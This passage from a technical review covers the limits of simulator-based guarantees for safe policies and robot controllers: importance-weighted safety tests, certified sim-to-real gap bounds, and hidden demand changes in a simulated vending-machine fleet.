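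The simulator's quality does not affect this guarantee, but a poor simulator produces candidates that need more real data to pass, or never pass. The guarantee requires that the first policy is safe, that costs are bounded, that the candidate was not trained or chosen using the records that test it, and that the environment stays the same between the test and the deployment. "Safe" here means that the expected cost is below the cost limit, so a safe policy can still cause accidents. The guarantee also requires a known upper limit on the weights. Dejavu reduces any weight above this limit to the limit, which makes the estimated cost too low. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking for this by averaging the weights, since the average falls below 1 when any have been reduced.

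### Certified simulation gaps

Another approach is to measure the error in advance and design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. They run both from a grid of states and commands, and train a neural network to output an upper bound on the difference between them at every grid point. To extend the bound to every state and command, they add a margin based on the grid spacing and on how quickly the difference and the network's output can change. A controller that achieves its goal in the simple model despite any error within this bound will also achieve it in the simulator.

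The margin can be large. In a test with a small wheeled robot, the network's bound on one coordinate was at most 0.11 metres per step on the grid. With the reported constants, the theorem adds about 0.2 metres, while the robot moves at most 0.3 metres along that coordinate in one step. Collecting the data and computing the bound took about a day and a half for a robot with only two position coordinates and two velocity commands.

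This method assumes that the simulator is deterministic. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller from an earlier deterministic method 1,000 times in a simulator with random noise, and it collided with obstacles 44 times. Their new method samples each grid point many times and bounds the error in the average next state, with a stated confidence. It assumes a finite set of commands, a known limit on the variance of the noise, and limits on how quickly the dynamics change between grid points. A bound on the average does not by itself limit how far a single run can stray. The proof establishes the confidence for one state and command at a time, so the confidence that the bound holds everywhere at once is lower.

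Both certificates compare a model with a simulator, and they extend to the real robot only if the simulator is accurate enough. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the certified error plus the simulator's error. The simulator's error is unknown, and measuring it would require placing the real robot in every state on the grid.

### Hidden state and changes that the data cannot reveal

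Simulators often leave out variables that nobody records. Suppose half of all machines never fail, the other half fail with probability 0.02 per step, and the two kinds look identical. A new machine fails in its first step with probability 0.01. After 100 steps most of the fragile machines have failed, so a machine that still works fails in the next step with probability of about 0.0023. A model with a single failure probability cannot be accurate both for an owner who replaces machines early and for one who keeps them, because the best value depends on the policy.

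Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study what happens when such a hidden variable changes over time. A shop that stocks ten units a day and sells out has the same records whether customers want ten units or twenty, so updating the simulator from those records will never reveal that demand has doubled. If the best alternative's daily profit advantage grows by 0.001 units each day, the total loss is about 5 units after 100 days and 20 after 200, growing with the square of time.

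To discover the change, the shop has to order more than its simulator recommends, and this loses money if demand has not changed. Parikh and colleagues compare continuing exploration in all shops with a limited experiment, which tries other actions at random in a sample of shops for a fixed period. The experiment has a budget for expected loss but uses the simulator to predict that loss, so the budget is reliable if the environment has not changed but may not be if it has.

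In tests on a simulated fleet of vending machines, none of these strategies beat the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes cost little. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating the simulator from ordinary sales records worked best. When demand changed at many machines, experiments worked best in most simulated cases, although an exploration method did better when the change was slowest.
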